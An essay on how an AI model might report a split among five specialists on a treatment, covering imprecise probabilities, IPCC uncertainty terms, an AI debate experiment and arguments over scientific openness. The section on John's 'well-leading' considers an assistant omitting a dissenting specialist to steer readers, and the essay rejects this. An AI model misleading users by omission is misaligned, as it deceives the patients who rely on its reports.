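A single extreme opinion can make the range almost useless. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows how the group will pool its opinions and submits a credence close to 0 or 1, which could stretch the range to, say, 0.01 to 0.99. They know of no settled way to give such an expert less weight. A company that hired one specialist to submit a credence of 0.01 would therefore change the range as much as an honest researcher with the same opinion.

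Reporting only the two ends of each range can lose information too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing blue is between 0 and 2/3, and so is the chance of drawing yellow. Someone who sees only those ranges can't tell that the two chances always add up to 2/3.

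Evidence can make a range wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin with "works" on one side and "doesn't work" on the other. Before anyone looks, the chance that it landed on "works" is exactly 0.5. If someone who knows whether the treatment works then reveals only that the coin landed on the correct side, the chance that it landed on "works" becomes the chance that the treatment works, which is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Critics often count this effect, called dilation, against imprecise probabilities, but Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories.

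Developers would also struggle to test whether an assistant's ranges are good. Elkin and Pettigrew report that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to score the accuracy of imprecise credences, and that several impossibility results rule out a close equivalent of the Brier score.

### Deciding with a range

A patient has to accept the treatment or refuse it, and a range may not help with that. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that no good rule connects ranges to choices. His example happens to use the same range, 10% to 80%, for some claim. He offers two bets on the claim, one straight after the other:

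- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so rejecting both makes no sense for someone who cares only about money. A person with a single probability never has to reject both, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. But the range from 10% to 80% includes probabilities above 60%, where Bet A looks bad, and probabilities below 40%, where Bet B looks bad. Many of the rules philosophers have proposed for such ranges therefore permit rejecting both.

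One solution is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it is odd for it to determine a precise price for every bet.

These rules look even worse when applied to a medical decision. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects only if the chance that it works is above 50%. One rule that Elkin and Pettigrew describe rejects an option only if every probability in the set favours the same alternative, so here the patient may either accept or refuse. A more cautious rule compares the worst cases, so the patient must refuse because of the dissenter's 0.1, whatever the other four specialists think. Using the midpoint also leads to refusal, and the midpoint depends only on the two most extreme credences, so a form of pooling that seemed to treat everyone equally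 can let one specialist decide.

Some philosophers defend ranges against Elga. Chandler shows that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and argues that Elga gave no reason to insist on the stronger one. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to provide the missing theory of how to choose when probabilities are ranges. Neither reply solves the practical problem of a patient who has been told "10% to 80%" and must decide this week. An assistant can report the range to describe what the specialists think, but it should add a single estimate if the user has to act.

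### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales for uncertainty. Likelihood is a probability. Confidence, rated from "very low" to "very high", depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. A report can give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads with very high confidence. It might also give an untested treatment a 50% chance of working, but with very low confidence.

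*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told authors to work out early where they might need to describe a range of views and where the team might need a collective finding. It also asked each team to agree on a balanced process for this before any dispute came up. An assistant's developers could do the same, since a weighting rule set in advance is harder to skew towards a preferred answer.

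Under the guidance, authors should give the likelihood of an event only when confidence is high or very high. The five specialists disagree too much for that, so an IPCC team would probably give their dispute a confidence level and an explanation, but no number. This avoids false precision, but readers have to invent a number themselves.

Readers often misinterpret probability terms even when the IPCC has defined them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely", which means more than 90%, to mean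 around 70%.

When participants saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their estimates were closer to the official meaning and varied less between languages. Even then, only 40% of people gave figures that matched the IPCC's definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that some participants' opinions about the climate may have affected their answers. He also proposes redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage. In samples from Australia and the United Kingdom, definitions based on how Americans use the words matched about 40% of estimates, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

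The terms also overlap. In the list that GreenFacts reproduces, "about as likely as not" covers 33% to 66% and "more likely than not" covers everything above 50%. An estimate of 62% fits both, so an assistant could make the treatment sound doubtful or promising while using either term correctly. Writing "62%" beside the term would prevent most of the misunderstanding.

IPCC authors don't fully separate the two scales either. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) asked them what probabilities they associated with phrases such as "likely". They gave wider ranges when the phrase came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". This reading is reasonable, but it means that the confidence scale changes how people understand the likelihood scale. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) notes that the framework had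 not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

An assistant can avoid much of this confusion by replacing the confidence level with the reason for it. "About 75%, but all five specialists rely on the same three small trials" is clearer than "likely (low confidence)".

### Hearing two advocates or one

The best-arguments form assumes that people judge better after hearing both sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged whether a claim was true, talked to one or two AI advisers, and then judged it again.

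In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either one. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for a side that the researchers had assigned at random, so it was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. These were the percentages of correct judgements:

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
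|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about the same amount for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over a single adviser was large for people with mainstream views, but smaller and not statistically significant for sceptics. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and 9% of debates.

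Participants remained overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so participants did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after hearing one adviser.

The result is weaker evidence for presenting both sides than it seems, because the single adviser didn't choose its side. The researchers' figures imply that participants ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for the false answer. An adviser that chose its own side would beat the debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time, assuming people responded to it the same way. Hearing two advocates protects people well against an adviser that may be no better than chance, but a reliable adviser may do more good by giving its conclusion.

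Following a debate also demands more of people than reading a summary. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the advocates cited sources and answered each other. Koehler's readers, who saw one short comment from each side, underestimated how much economists agreed. The findings are compatible, since Koehler asked about agreement among experts and Rahman and colleagues asked whether claims were true. A pair of short arguments could mislead people about how many experts are on each side, even if a long exchange helps them work out which side is right.

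The human participants saw only COVID-19 claims, and the researchers tested climate claims with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, copies of GPT-4o that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the advocates knew those backgrounds. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may argue better both for the truth and against it. Rahman and colleagues didn't test an adviser that explains both sides and then gives its own estimate, which is roughly what the layered report does.

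### Testing the layered report

The layered report handles fairness and accuracy in separate parts, so neither part has to be distorted to suit the other. For fairness, the specialists can check that the count and the critic's objection represent them correctly. Developers can measure accuracy by scoring the estimates over many such questions once the answers are known.

A report that gives both the count and the estimate is hardest to write when the two support opposite conclusions. Suppose the dissenter was right about 18 of 20 earlier treatments and the other four specialists were each right about 12 of 20. Together, their verdicts support a 36% probability that the treatment works. The assistant would have to write that four of the five specialists say the treatment works but that it probably doesn't, which sounds like a contradiction until the reader reaches the track records.

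Many readers may not get that far. If someone reads only the first sentence and takes "four of the five" to mean an 80% chance, their expected Brier score is 0.19 worse than if they had used the best estimate. The assistant can reduce this risk by putting the count and the estimate in one sentence: "Four of the five specialists say the treatment works, but the one who disagrees has a much better record, and the best estimate is 36%." If there is room for only one, it should be the one the user asked for.

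Publishing the weights also invites complaints. The four specialists may object to counting for less, and a company that sells the treatment may look for flaws in the dissenter's record. Some complaints would be justified. The estimate rises above 50% if her true hit rate is below about 84%, and a specialist with a hit rate of 83% would get at least 18 out of 20 right about three times in ten. The 36% estimate is therefore fragile, and nobody could discover this if the assistant didn't publish the weights. The assistant could show people which fact to argue about by adding, "This depends on one specialist's record on 20 treatments."

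Explaining the weights still takes up room that could go to the specialists' arguments, and a dissenter whose view determines the estimate will get more attention than one whose view doesn't. An assistant can link to a longer version, but it still has to choose what to put first.

### John's case against openness

A deeper objection is that openness can make readers less accurate. John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, sets out the argument and replies to it. On John's account, people who learn from scientists rely on two assumptions:

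1. If a claim meets scientific standards, they should accept it.
2. Scientific institutions work well enough that when scientists make a claim, the best explanation is that it meets those standards.

People who reject climate science usually doubt the second assumption. John thinks they judge it by a "folk philosophy of science", a popular picture of research that differs greatly from how scientists work. In 2009, someone published private emails between climate scientists, one of which mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore writes that the emails showed nothing like fraud, but they looked terrible to people who expected science to be tidier. Openness about how scientists work can therefore make people stop trusting scientists who deserve their trust.

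John instead proposes "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading, in which scientists may gloss over complications and uncertainties if this brings people to the best-supported belief. He would still forbid "wishful speaking", the spoken equivalent of wishful thinking.

The argument applies to the layered report. A reader who thinks real experts always agree may see a split of 4 to 1 and conclude that the whole field is guesswork. If the evidence strongly supports the majority, an assistant that left out the dissenter would give this reader a more accurate belief about the treatment.

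Moore replies that well-leading is a deception that works only while it stays secret, and only on people who already trust the speaker. If the audience finds out, it will trust the experts even less. He compares it to medicine in 1961, when a survey suggested that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

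An assistant that leaves out a dissenting specialist is especially likely to be found out, because users can ask follow-up questions, compare answers with friends and look up the specialists themselves. A patient who discovers the omission has reason to doubt everything else the assistant has told them, including on topics where it left nothing out.

Moore also argues that people rarely judge experts without help. They rely on journalists, elected representatives, campaign groups and others who have looked more closely. These intermediaries need the details that most readers skip. During the AIDS epidemic, activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and Moore thinks such criticism can lead to better science. Distrust can be useful because it makes people investigate and build safeguards.

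John is still right that raw disclosure can mislead. Readers can misinterpret a bare count, which is a good reason to explain the disagreement. For example, an assistant could add that specialists often disagree about a new treatment and that all five in this case accept the trial data. It can also put technical details on a linked page, as long as none of them would change the reader's mind.

### Letting the user choose the weights

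An assistant could avoid some arguments about weights by letting users set them. This seems respectful, and some users know something relevant, for example that one of the specialists treats patients like them.

But the choice of weights can determine the answer. If the dissenter has weight w and the other four share the rest equally, linear pooling gives 0.75 − 0.65w, which falls below 50% once her weight exceeds about 38%. A user who hopes the treatment is useless can move a slider until the estimate supports that view, and the result will still look like expert opinion.

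Users would do less harm if they chose the weighting rule before seeing who said what. For example, they might decide to give company-funded specialists half the usual weight, and only then see the result. The assistant could show its own estimate beside theirs and explain the difference. It could also let them change an assumption, such as whether the specialists relied on the same trials, instead of a weight.

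Patients alone should decide how high the chance of success must be to justify the side effects. One patient may accept the treatment at 30% and another may refuse it at 80% without either being wrong about the evidence.
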